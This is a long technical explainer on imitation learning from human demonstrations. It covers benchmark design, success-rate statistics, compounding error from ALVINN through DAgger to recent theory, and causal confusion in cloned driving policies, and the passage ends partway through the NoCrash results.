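# Imitation learning benchmarks built from diverse human demonstrations, and what they test about generalisation

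## What imitation learning is and how a benchmark tests it

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train a program to act by copying recorded examples of someone doing the task. Researchers use it to teach robot arms to handle objects, cars to steer, and software agents to play games or operate websites. It is useful because nobody has to write rules for a task like picking up a carrot; a person can record examples instead. It is hard to find out what the program has learned, because a robot that replays a memorised movement looks the same as one that can put vegetables on plates until something in the kitchen moves. Benchmarks, which are standard tasks with standard data and fixed scoring, should distinguish between the two, and some do so much better than others.

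### Demonstrations and behaviour cloning

A robot arm putting a carrot on a plate receives an observation several times a second: camera pictures, the position of its gripper, and how far the gripper is open. It responds with an action, which sets where the gripper goes next and whether it opens or closes. The rule that turns observations into actions is called the policy, and it is nearly always a neural network. A demonstration is a recording of the task, stored as a sequence of observation-action pairs. Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute run their robots at ten pairs a second in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), and at that rate a twenty-second demonstration yields 200 pairs.

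Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, treats those pairs as ordinary training data, much as an image classifier treats photographs and their labels. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, sets the procedure out in four steps: collect demonstrations, choose a form for the policy, choose a loss (a number that measures how badly the policy's outputs match the recorded ones), and adjust the policy until the loss is as small as possible. For a policy that outputs probabilities, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give the usual loss, which for N recorded pairs comes to

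$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i).$$

Here s is what the policy observes, a is what the demonstrator did, θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, and π(a|s) is the probability the policy assigns to that action. If the demonstrator closed the gripper and the policy gave closing a probability of 0.9, the penalty for that pair is about 0.11. At a probability of 0.5 the penalty is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. Training lowers the average penalty over all the recordings. Because movements vary continuously, π is a probability density for them. If the policy predicts one movement with a bell curve of fixed width around it, minimising the average penalty is equivalent to minimising the average squared distance between predicted and recorded movements. In practice, s often also includes the last few observations and a written instruction.

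The loss measures agreement with the demonstrator only in situations the demonstrator encountered, and it doesn't measure whether the carrot reaches the plate. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states the underlying assumption that the expert acts optimally and that the demonstrations are enough to infer the correct action for any state. Both parts of this assumption are doubtful for human recordings.

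### Where human demonstrations come from

Most robot demonstrations come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely while the system records the robot's sensor readings and actions. The controls vary a lot. According to *ROVER* (2025), four operators used a 3D SpaceMouse, a desktop controller for moving things in three dimensions, to record 50 demonstrations of each basic task in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen. *Towards Diverse Behaviors* (Jia, Blessing and colleagues, 2024) used an Xbox gamepad for pushing tasks and augmented reality for stacking blocks. Some groups record people doing the task with hand-held devices, without a robot.

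A program can provide the demonstrations instead, using either a script or a motion planner that computes a path from the known positions of the objects. This is cheaper, but the data look different, since people hesitate. In some of the recordings that Barreiros and colleagues collected, the arm hardly moves at first, because the operator made a mistake or the interface loaded after logging had begun. Policies trained on these recordings had trouble getting started. Cutting everything before the gripper had moved 5 cm or turned 15 degrees helped policies trained on a single simulated task but, to the team's surprise, made their large pretrained policy worse.

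People also miss a grasp, back off and try again, and these recoveries are valuable because they show what to do after a mistake. Jia and colleagues fault an earlier scripted benchmark, Block-Push, for having little variance and no such fallback strategies. In their own pushing task, recordings differ widely in length because the demonstrators differed in experience. Operators also differ in personal style. In its summary of the robomimic study of human demonstrations, Stanford AI Lab notes that an operator's next move can depend on the control device and on the moves just made, which need not appear in the current camera image. Two operators may therefore respond differently to the same image, for reasons the policy cannot observe.

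Machine-generated demonstrations can also be confusing to copy, so they differ from human ones only in degree. *Chain-of-Thought Predictive Control* (2023) notes that planners, like people, act on computations that the recording leaves out, and that some planners choose at random.

"Diverse demonstrations" can mean four things, and it pays to ask which one a benchmark offers:

- Different people did the recording, each with their own habits.
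- The demonstrators differed in skill. Robomimic's six operators form three pairs, graded worse, okay and better.
- The recordings contain different correct solutions, such as picking up a cup by its handle or by its rim. D3IL, the benchmark that Jia and colleagues built, includes 24 routes past the same obstacles.
- The scenes or the tasks vary. Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCasa365*, offer 2,500 simulated kitchens for training.

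Each kind of diversity can occur without the others. Four operators may all carry the carrot along the same path over the same counter, while one person could record the task in fifty kitchens. The kinds also cause different problems in training. Uneven skill means that some of the actions the policy learns to copy are bad. When there are several correct solutions, good actions can conflict, and a policy that averages a grasp on the handle with one on the rim may grip neither. Varied scenes also make training harder, but they are the only one of the four that gives a policy direct experience of different kitchens. A dataset recorded by six operators at one counter has plenty of human variety but provides no evidence about other kitchens.

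### From task to success rate

A benchmark of this type starts with a set of tasks. RoboCasa365 has 365 kitchen tasks, of which 65 need a single skill, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button, and 300 need several skills in sequence. Each task also needs a test for success, which in simulation is usually a short piece of code. Barreiros and colleagues give the example of a condition that is true when the centre of an apple is close enough to the centre of a bin.

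Next comes the dataset. Operators recorded 100 demonstrations for each of 300 tasks, 30,000 in all. Then everyone who enters a method trains on the same recordings; Nasiriany and colleagues trained four policies this way. (Three of them began from publicly released robot models that had already learned from other data, so the shared dataset was not their whole education.)

The trained policy then acts on its own in a simulator. Each attempt is called a rollout. The simulator places the objects, the policy chooses an action, and the policy's next observation shows how that action changed the scene. The rollout ends when the policy succeeds or time runs out, and the success rate is the share of rollouts that succeed. GR00T N1.5, the best of the four policies, reached 43.0% on single-skill tasks, 9.6% on multi-step tasks included in its training demonstrations, and 4.4% on multi-step tasks that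 were not.

A success rate depends on the test as much as on the policy. Barreiros and colleagues say they could raise or lower theirs by widening the range of starting conditions. Their policies did better at turning a mug the right way up on the real robot than in simulation. Much of that gap seems to have come from different time limits, because the real success rate fell to a similar level when they cut the real attempts off at the simulator's limit. Definitions of success also vary. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 papers on learned control of robot hands and found that 98 state a success criterion and no two criteria are the same. A plain success rate also gives no credit for a near miss, so a policy that drops the carrot at the edge of the plate scores the same as one that never moves.

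Offline evaluation needs no simulator or robot, so there is no risk of breaking anything. It sets aside some demonstrations, shows the policy the recorded observations, and measures how closely its predictions match the recorded actions. But this measure is a poor guide to whether the policy will succeed at the task. When the Stanford researchers picked the version of a policy with the lowest loss on held-out demonstrations, its success rate was 50 to 100% worse than that of the best version from the same training run.

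The gap has several causes. An offline score penalises a policy for taking the carrot from the left when the demonstrator took it from the right, although both work. It also weights every action equally, so a policy can match 195 of 200 actions and still fail because the other five were the ones where the gripper closed. Most important, the recorded observations don't include the consequences of the policy's own mistakes. In a rollout, one small error can lead to unfamiliar states and larger errors (compounding error). This is why imitation benchmarks score policies on rollouts, even though training is supervised.

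Rollouts on real hardware are slow. Abuelsamen estimates that properly comparing two policies on three tasks, including a test on unfamiliar objects, would take 942 attempts, or about 16 hours at a minute each, not counting repairs and scoring.

### Five levels of generalisation

Generalisation means succeeding in conditions that the demonstrations did not cover. These conditions can be new in different ways, and the carrot task distinguishes the five levels used from here on.

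| Level | What the demonstrations show | What the test asks |
|---|---|---|
| New starting positions | A carrot at many spots on one counter, carried to a plate | The same, with the carrot at a spot not recorded |
| Changed appearance or layout | One kitchen, a white plate, daylight | Another kitchen, a blue plate, lamplight, the sink on the other side |
| New combinations of known parts | Carrot onto plate; knife into sink | Carrot into sink |
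| New tasks | Picking things up and putting them down | Peeling the carrot |
| The demonstrator's goal in a new setting | Carrot onto plate, where the plate always stands beside the stove | Carrot onto plate, with the plate at the far end and a bowl beside the stove |

In the last row, the demonstrations fit two goals equally well, "onto the plate" and "beside the stove". Although the row looks like a change of layout, it also tests which goal a policy learned. A policy that learned the second will carry the carrot smoothly to the wrong place.

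The order of the rows is not a scale of difficulty. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025), which uses the same carrot and plate as its example, classifies a change as visual if the first image differs, semantic if the instruction differs, and behavioural if an expert would have to move differently. Repainting the whole kitchen is a purely visual change, so the old movements still work. Sliding the carrot a little to the left hardly alters the image, but the arm has to move to a new position. A policy may handle either of these changes and fail at the other.

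Whether a task counts as new or as a new combination of known parts depends on how the parts are defined. The tasks in RoboCasa365's hardest group, labelled unseen, are new as whole activities, but the training data cover all 65 single-skill tasks. The unseen group therefore tests in large part whether a policy can combine known skills in a new sequence. A score on it is weaker evidence of whether the policy can perform movements that nobody demonstrated.

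Many benchmarks test only the first level in the table, or not even that. Robomimic is at level one because it draws its starting positions from the same range in training and testing. In *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025) object that in the Atari games and simulated bodies often used for imitation learning, agents face the same conditions in testing as in training. Their own environment, Labyrinth, generates mazes and checks that none appears in both the training and the test set. The level tested can change which method performs better. Abuelsamen describes Bench2Dex, a benchmark for two-handed robots, on which the best policy under matched conditions succeeded in about half its rollouts. When several conditions shifted at once, it succeeded in only a fifth, and another policy did better.

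### How far to trust 80% on 50 rollouts

Suppose the robot gets the carrot onto the plate in 40 of 50 rollouts. The reported success rate is 80%, but another 50 rollouts would probably give a different number. If each rollout succeeds independently with the same unknown probability, the standard error of the estimate is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 0.057. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a rough 95% confidence interval of 69% to 91%. If the whole experiment were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the intervals computed this way would contain the true rate.

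That shortcut breaks down near the extremes. For a policy that succeeds 50 times out of 50 it gives an interval of zero width, as if there were no doubt left. The Wilson interval avoids this. With p̂ for the observed rate, n for the number of rollouts and z = 1.96, its two ends are

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

If a policy succeeds in 40 of 50 rollouts, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for its true success rate is 67% to 89%. A policy with a true rate of 70% would succeed in at least 40 of 50 rollouts about 8% of the time.

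Success rates are much less certain when they come from fewer attempts. For 8 successes in 10, *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists an interval from 49% to 94%. For 160 in 200, the interval narrows to between 74% and 85%. Halving the width takes about four times as many attempts. *RoboLab* (2026) points out that averages over many tasks are steadier than figures for single tasks, and it recommends at least 100 attempts per task for comparing policies task by task.

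Small samples make comparisons between policies especially unreliable, because both success rates are uncertain. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) gives an example in which one policy made a pancake in 15 of 18 attempts (83%) and another in 11 of 17 (65%), yet there is still an 11% chance that the second policy is better. Sample sizes like these are normal. Among the papers in Abuelsamen's survey that report the number of real-robot trials per condition, the most common number is ten. Barreiros and colleagues, who ran 50 trials per condition on hardware and 200 in simulation, suspect that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise.

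Even a narrow confidence interval applies only to the trained network and the range of starting conditions that were tested. Training again from a different random start could produce a better or worse network. Abuelsamen argues that for a claim about unfamiliar objects, the sample size that counts is the number of objects, about 93 for a margin of error of ten percentage points. Fifty rollouts with the same unfamiliar carrot show how well the robot handles that carrot, but not how well it would handle a parsnip.

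## Errors that accumulate: from ALVINN in 1989 to present theory

### ALVINN and the driver who never drifted

A policy that copies a careful demonstrator gets no examples of how to correct its own mistakes. Researchers met this problem with ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), one of the first neural networks to steer a real vehicle, a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau (1989) trained the first version on 1,200 computer-generated road images rather than on a person's driving. Each image was paired with the turn that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. The trained network drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. Pomerleau hoped to train later versions on live driving, and warned that such a network would also need examples of returning to the road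 centre after an error.

In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau (1991) trained ALVINN while a person drove the van at about 4 miles per hour for roughly five minutes. The network learned by behaviour cloning, using the camera image, shrunk to 30 by 32 pixels, and the direction in which the person was steering. But a competent driver stays near the middle of the road, so the camera never records the view from a metre too far left, and the driver never demonstrates how to steer back. When the network drives, it will sometimes stray and have to respond to a view that was missing from its training.

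In *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving*, Pomerleau explains why he rejected having the driver swerve on purpose to teach the network to recover. Someone would have to switch learning off while the van left the road and on again while it returned, or the network would learn to leave the road too. Swerving would also take time and be dangerous in traffic. The first objection applies to human demonstrations of any task. If a demonstrator fumbles a grasp and then recovers, plain behaviour cloning copies both the mistake and the recovery.

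Pomerleau made the missing views in software instead. The program shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 0.25 metres, so that the van appeared to be up to 1.75 metres out of place. The steering labels had to change as well. In the method he describes, the program picks the point the driver was heading for, a distance *l* ahead, and finds the arc that reaches it from the shifted position. If driving straight on would miss that point by a distance *d*, the arc has radius

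$$r = \frac{l^2 + d^2}{2d}.$$

On a straight road, with *l* = 20 metres and a shift of 1 metre, the curve back to the centre is gentle, with a radius of about 200 metres.

Long straight stretches caused a separate problem, because a run of nearly identical images made the network lose its ability to steer through bends. The program therefore kept a buffer of 200 scenes. Each new image and its fourteen shifted copies replaced ten scenes the network already handled well and five random ones. After about 50 rounds, the network could drive on parts of the road it had never seen, at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

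Shifting an image to create an artificial correction left an empty strip at the edge, and the first method of filling it smeared the painted lane line sideways. The length of the smear correlated with the correct steering direction, so the network learned to rely on it and drove poorly on real images, which have no smears. This is an early case of causal confusion, in which a policy relies on a cue that accompanies the right action without causing it. Filling the strip along the direction of the road cut the average steering error on 100 test images from 3.5 output units to 2.2.

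Shifted images supply only the corrections that their designer thinks of. Pomerleau (1992), in *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving*, reports that a four-minute training run contains few passing cars, if any, and that a passing car could make the network drive erratically. He added modelled examples of such rare events, and a network trained on two miles of highway then drove 21.2 miles. The method also relies on a simple geometric formula for steering back to a lane, and no comparable formula exists for correcting a gripper that has closed on half a carrot.

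### How one error in a thousand can cost ten steps in a hundred

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage small errors can do in general. Suppose a task lasts T steps, a number that researchers call the horizon. Each step costs between 0 and 1, for example 1 whenever the van is off the road. On the states that the demonstrator visits, the policy picks a different action from the demonstrator's in a fraction ε of steps. If J is the expected total cost of a rollout, π the policy and π* the demonstrator, then

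$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

A simple version of the argument, for a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same state, has four steps:

1. Until the policy first disagrees with the demonstrator, it visits the states that the demonstrator would have visited.
2. The chance that the first disagreement comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t, the policy's error rate at step t on the demonstrator's states. The average of these T error rates is ε.
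3. After that disagreement the policy may be somewhere unfamiliar. The training data guarantee nothing there, so in the worst case it pays the full cost for all T − t + 1 remaining steps.
4. The expected extra cost is at most the sum of ε_t × (T − t + 1) over all steps. Since no factor in brackets exceeds T, and the ε_t add up to Tε, the total is at most T × Tε.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the policy would lose Tε = 0.1 steps per rollout on average if each error affected only one step. The bound allows a loss of T²ε = 10 steps.

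A policy can lose the full 10 if it makes the wrong first move in one rollout out of ten, never recovers, and otherwise agrees with the demonstrator perfectly. Its average error rate is still 0.001, but a tenth of its rollouts fail from the first step. If the same errors are spread evenly over the hundred steps and the policy still never recovers, the loss is about 4.9. The loss grows with T² in both cases, but this depends on the third step, which assumes that a policy stays lost after its first mistake. A van that drifts a little and happens to steer back loses almost nothing.

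### DAgger: asking the expert about the policy's own mistakes

If the trouble is that the policy trains on the demonstrator's states and then acts in its own, the natural remedy is to train it on its own. Ross and Bagnell had proposed training a separate policy for each time step, which is impractical for long tasks. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced a simpler method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation):

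1. The expert performs the task, and a policy trains on the recording, as in ordinary behaviour cloning.
2. That policy acts, makes mistakes and ends up in states that the expert never entered.
3. The expert labels every state along the way with the action he or she would have taken there.
4. The new pairs join all the earlier ones, and a new policy trains on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the method keeps the policy that does best in validation.

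In early rounds, the expert may take control at randomly chosen steps so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the dataset with useless states.

Ross and colleagues tested this on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space and a human expert with a joystick. Training a cloned policy on more laps of expert driving did not help, because the laps were nearly all alike. After 15 rounds of DAgger, at one lap per round, the kart no longer fell off the track at all. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against an obstacle. Its expert, a planning program, always jumped well before the obstacle, so no demonstration showed how to get unstuck. With DAgger, the policy got stuck during training, the expert labelled those situations, and the policy learned to get free.

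DAgger's gain was much smaller in a handwriting task, where the program identifies a word letter by letter and uses its previous guess as part of the next input. Training with correct previous letters gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger gave 85.5%. A mistake in this task changes only a small part of the next input. DAgger's benefit seems to depend on how much one action can change the policy's next input.

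Its guarantee replaces T²ε with uTε_N plus a constant, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to T. If one mistake ruins the task, as when the robot drops an egg, u can be as large as T and the growth is quadratic again. ε_N is the error of the best available policy on all the states visited during training. Because these include states reached through the learner's mistakes, ε_N may well be larger than the ε of a policy cloned from clean demonstrations.

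The proof assumes either a bounded, strongly convex loss (bowl-shaped, with a single minimum) or a learner whose average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best fixed policy. The linear models in the two games meet this condition, but deep networks generally do not. The theorem guarantees only that some policy in the sequence is good, so the method ends with validation to choose one.

The method also needs many labels. The kart needed about 1,000 labelled images per lap, or 15,000 by the fifteenth round. Mario needed 5,000 per round for 20 rounds, which was practical because a program did the labelling. A human expert has to judge thousands of situations produced by the learner's bad driving, and that driving has to happen first, which is easier to arrange in a game than in a real van. Most benchmarks built on human demonstrations publish a fixed dataset, so an expert can't label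 the learner's new mistakes, and any corrections have to be in the data already.

### When length stops mattering

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that behaviour cloning's penalty on long tasks depends on the loss and on the kind of policy. For over a decade, the standard view had been that behaviour cloning incurs this penalty and interactive methods like DAgger avoid it. The older argument takes ε as given, so the chance of at least one mistake, which can be as high as Tε, grows with the length of the task. Log loss, the behaviour-cloning loss given earlier, when summed over a demonstration, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy would choose that whole sequence of actions. Minimising it therefore controls the chance of departing from the demonstrator anywhere in a rollout, however long.

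With n demonstrations and a finite set Π of candidate policies, the guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here J stands for reward rather than cost, π̂ is the trained policy, and R is the largest total reward that a rollout can earn. The formula does not contain T. For a task that the policy either completes or fails, R is 1. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the policy's success rate is at most 14 percentage points below the demonstrator's, whether the task takes a hundred steps or ten thousand. If every step earns its own reward, R equals T and the loss grows in proportion to T rather than T².

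Several conditions have to hold:

- The set of candidates must include the demonstrator's own policy.
- One network must serve for all time steps. With a separate policy for each step, the number of candidates explodes and the horizon returns through log |Π|.
- The demonstrator must be deterministic, always doing the same thing in the same state.

The second condition is rarely a problem, since nearly everyone trains one network. The other two are less likely to hold for human operators. If operators act on things that the camera misses, no network given only its images can represent their policy. Demonstrations from six operators with different habits also look like those of one demonstrator who acts at random. For random demonstrators, Foster and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee, in which the error shrinks as 1/√n instead of 1/n. If each step earns a reward, the number of demonstrations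 needed can again grow with T², and no algorithm can avoid this in general.

They also prove that, without further assumptions about the policies, no interactive method can improve on log-loss cloning in general. The Mario result is compatible with this proof, because they expect interaction to help in practice for reasons their assumptions leave out, such as a network that cannot quite represent the expert. In their experiments on a simulated walking body and an Atari game, the gap to the expert did not widen on longer tasks once they had put rewards on a common scale. The experts in these experiments were trained policies, not people.

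### Why continuous actions are harder

Both bounds so far count an error whenever the policy's action differs from the demonstrator's. This works for a game controller with four buttons, but a gripper command is a real number, so a policy that predicts 3.01 centimetres where the operator moved 3.00 has made an error. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that a learner can estimate a gently varying function to within about 1/n from n exact samples and still never expect an exact match. In that case ε is 1 and the T²ε bound is uninformative. It is more sensible to measure the distance between the two actions and ask whether small distances stay small.

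Errors may accumulate even in a strongly stable system, one that returns exponentially fast to its undisturbed path after any disturbance. The proof uses two such systems that look identical in the demonstrations. In a simplified version, the state has two coordinates. The first measures sideways deviation, which never occurs in the demonstrations, but the expert does respond to the second. In one of the systems, a coupling between the coordinates maintains stability, and copying the expert's response cancels that coupling.

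From then on, each step multiplies a sideways deviation by 1.4 + *a* in one system and by −0.9 + *a* in the other, where *a* is the strength of the policy's own sideways response. (These figures come from setting the construction's free parameter to 0.4.) The deviation shrinks in the first system only if *a* is between −2.4 and −0.4, and in the second only if *a* is between −0.1 and 1.9. No value works for both, and the demonstrations contain no information about which system the policy is in. With the best compromise, *a* = −0.25, the deviation grows by 15% per step in either system, so a one-millimetre error exceeds one metre after 50 steps.

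The full theorem covers smooth policies that look only at the current state and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. It also assumes that the learner doesn't know the system's dynamics and can't experiment with it. For every such learner, whatever its training algorithm, there is a stable system in which the error in rollouts exceeds the achievable training error by a factor that grows at least as fast as 1.05^T over T steps, up to a ceiling. Leaving constants aside, that factor is roughly 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. If the system may be unstable when left alone, then in enough dimensions no policy of any kind can avoid exponential growth in error when it learns from expert demonstrations alone.

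Simchowitz and colleagues used their construction as a small benchmark. During training, the loss on held-out demonstrations fell while the policies performed worse in rollouts. Random actions did better than the learned policies because disturbances to the system die out on their own. A diffusion policy, which samples its actions instead of predicting a single one, did better than ordinary cloning, and executing several actions at a time improved it further.

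This is a worst-case result about a system designed to be difficult. It proves that stability and a skilled demonstrator are not enough to prevent exponential growth in error, but not that a typical kitchen robot will have this problem. The walking body in Foster and colleagues' experiments also has continuous actions, and longer tasks did not worsen its performance. A positive counterpart to the theorem shows that plain behaviour cloning avoids the exponential growth if the demonstrations spread out enough around the expert's usual path.

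### Acting blind, and demonstrating with a shaky hand

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, study the two remaining options, changing the policy and changing the data. The first is action chunking, in which a policy predicts a short sequence of actions and executes all of it before observing the system again. In the two-system example, the damage comes from reacting at every step with the wrong correction. A policy that commits to a longer sequence makes no such corrections while executing it, which gives a stable system time to settle, although control engineers usually advise against acting without feedback. If a disturbance shrinks by 10% per step, about a tenth of it is left after 22 steps, so the system is nearly back on course when the policy next observes it.

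If the action chunks are long enough, the error in rollouts is at most a constant multiple of the error on demonstrations, however long the task is. The chunks need not be very long, because the required length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system and the policy. The theorem assumes that the system is stable without feedback and that small changes in state lead to proportionately small changes in action. It also assumes that the learned policy would be stable in some model of the system, even an inaccurate one. Zhang and colleagues list this last assumption as a limitation because ordinary training does not enforce it.

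Their robot test used a tool-hanging task from the robomimic benchmark. Executing somewhat longer chunks of actions raised the success rate sharply, and this mattered more than only predicting further ahead. The demonstrations came from a trained, deterministic policy and the learner had access to the full state, so neither human pauses nor hidden information can explain the effect. The arm is suited to chunking because the policy only sets a target for the gripper, while a fast low-level controller moves it there and corrects for disturbances. HalfCheetah, a simulated running body, has no such controller, and naive chunking failed badly on it.

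Systems of that kind need different data, which noise injection can provide. The expert chooses an action, the system executes it with a small random push added, and the dataset records the action the expert chose. The expert then has to correct for the effects of the pushes, so the dataset contains many corrections. Like Pomerleau's remedy, this provides examples of recovery, but the expert supplies the steering that his program had to calculate from geometry. It also avoids his objection to swerving, because the labels never include the pushes.

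On HalfCheetah, using the noisy actions as labels was catastrophic at a noise level where clean labels improved the policy. The dataset should also include some demonstrations without noise, because noise shifts the average path, and a policy trained only on noisy demonstrations can miss the undisturbed path. With an even mixture of the two, rollout error is guaranteed to grow at most in proportion to T, assuming smooth dynamics, a smooth policy, moderate noise and an expert who can recover from small pushes. On HalfCheetah, training with sufficiently strong noise did about as well as DAgger, with only one round of data collection and without running a half-trained policy.

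The experts in these tests were all programs. For a person operating a robot arm, the equivalent would be to add the noise between the hand controller and the arm, and record the hand's movements. Zhang and colleagues caution that uniform noise may be unsuitable for very dexterous work, which would include threading a needle.

### How length, control and recoveries move a benchmark score

Making a benchmark's tasks longer can lower scores a lot, even with no new objects. If a policy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a fatal mistake at every step, it completes about 90% of 100-step tasks, 82% of 200-step tasks and 37% of 1,000-step tasks.

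Compounding failures could explain why the best policy in RoboCasa365 does worse on multi-step tasks from its training data than on single skills, without any failure to generalise. The policy succeeds at single skills 43% of the time. If skills succeeded independently at that rate, a chain of two would work 18% of the time and a chain of three 8%. The policy's actual rate on these multi-step tasks is 9.6%, which falls between the two. The comparison is rough, because real skills vary in difficulty and a botched one makes the next harder. Only the further drop on multi-step tasks absent from training could reflect novelty.

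Two teams can also train on the same recordings and get different scores because one policy takes a new observation after every action and the other after every eight. The benchmark's designer also decides whether actions are gripper positions or raw motor commands, which can determine whether chunking makes a policy succeed or fail. A table of success rates should therefore include the number of actions each policy executes per observation and the type of controller. Otherwise, a reader may credit a new architecture with an improvement that came from the chunk length.

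Recoveries in the data are the hardest of the three to notice. Suppose two datasets each contain a hundred demonstrations with the same carrot on the same counter. The demonstrations in the first are flawless, while in the second the operator sometimes misses the carrot and tries again. The second may well produce the better policy, and someone comparing the scores could credit "diversity" in general rather than the few seconds of correction that helped. It may also produce the worse policy, if learning from the misses hurts more than the retries help.

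The same ambiguity affects the simplest test of generalisation, new starting positions. When a policy fails with the carrot at a spot absent from the demonstrations, it may have misjudged the spot, or it may have drifted off course on the way, as it would have with the carrot anywhere else. An easy check in a simulator is to start some rollouts from the exact scenes in the training demonstrations. If the policy fails there too, it has a problem that the new position did not cause.

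## Copying the wrong cue: driving policies from 2018 on

### The brake light

A policy can match its demonstrations closely and still have learned the wrong rule. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives a hypothetical example of two policies trained on the same driving recordings. The first receives images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second receives the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both reach a low training loss, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, and since the light comes on only after someone has braked, the car doesn't stop for a pedestrian.

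Suppose a driver alternates between braking for 50 frames and driving for 50, and the brake indicator in each frame shows what the driver did one frame earlier. A policy that copies the indicator gets two frames in every hundred wrong, the one where braking starts and the one where it ends. A policy that looks for pedestrians but misreads 5% of frames gets five wrong. The first policy has the lower prediction error, even though it never starts braking on its own and will eventually hit someone.

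Held-out recordings don't expose the policy's reliance on the brake light, because the light accompanies braking there too. The light stops being a reliable cue for when to brake only when the policy drives, since it then depends on the policy's own braking.

De Haan and colleagues built this fault into five simple tasks: MountainCar (getting a weak car up a hill), Hopper (a simulated one-legged body) and three Atari games. Programs supplied the demonstrations. In one version of each task, the policy also saw the demonstrator's previous action, which in the Atari games was a small number in the corner of the screen. All the policies reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations, but those that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward, or never earned it. In Pong, the policy that saw the number had a lower held-out loss but earned less reward.

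In published results from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, a policy that also saw the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better but drove worse. Its perplexity was 0.83, against 0.99 for the policy without that information (lower is better). When driving in the game, it had a distance score of 145 against 269, and 6.5 collisions against 3.4, though the collision counts varied a lot.

### Finding the right inputs by experiment

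The remedy in the same paper, targeted intervention, tests which inputs the policy should use:

1. During training, the program hides a random subset of the inputs from the network and tells it which ones are missing. One network thus learns to act under every possible mask.
2. The policy runs for an episode under one mask, and the program records the total reward.
3. A linear regression on these results estimates how much each input helps or hurts, and the next masks favour the helpful inputs.
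4. After a set number of episodes, the best mask stays in place.

With n inputs there are 2ⁿ masks. In Pong, the program first compressed each image into 30 numbers. That still leaves over a billion masks, so the program has to evaluate inputs one by one instead of trying every combination. A second version of the method doesn't need rewards. Instead, an expert says what to do in the states where the masked policies disagree most.

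On MountainCar and Hopper, the remedy recovered most of the lost reward and identified the correct inputs within a few tens of episodes. GAIL, a method that learns by comparing its own rollouts with the demonstrations, needed about 1,500 episodes on Hopper. In Pong and one other Atari game, the remedy did as well as a policy trained without the extra number. The version that queries an expert needed far fewer queries than DAgger on the two simpler tasks, but failed on the Atari games.

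The method works best when each input represents a single variable. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's three inputs together, the reward after 30 test episodes fell from −137 to −145, and with expert queries it fell from −140 to −165. A camera image also mixes variables, and they had not yet tried the method in realistic driving. Trying out wrong policies is also dangerous in a car, unlike in Pong.

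Later methods look for the same information elsewhere. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting state to find misleading inputs, without expert queries or rewards. Its tests cover only two small control tasks. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where a person was looking, which are direct evidence of what the person was responding to.

### NoCrash and the car that would not start

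Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, tested cloned policies in a more realistic setting, the driving simulator CARLA. Their benchmark, NoCrash, has 25 routes in each of two towns, with three levels of traffic. The training data cover one town and four kinds of weather, and the test adds the second town and two more kinds of weather. An episode succeeds if the car reaches its goal in time without a collision above a set force. Running a red light counts as failure only if it leads to a crash.

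Their best policy, CILRS, receives one camera image, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left". Trained on ten hours of driving, it had these success rates in percent:

| Traffic | Training town, training weather | Training town, new weather | New town, training weather | New town, new weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 97 | 96 | 66 | 90 |
| Regular | 83 | 77 | 49 | 56 |
| Dense | 42 | 47 | 23 | 24 |

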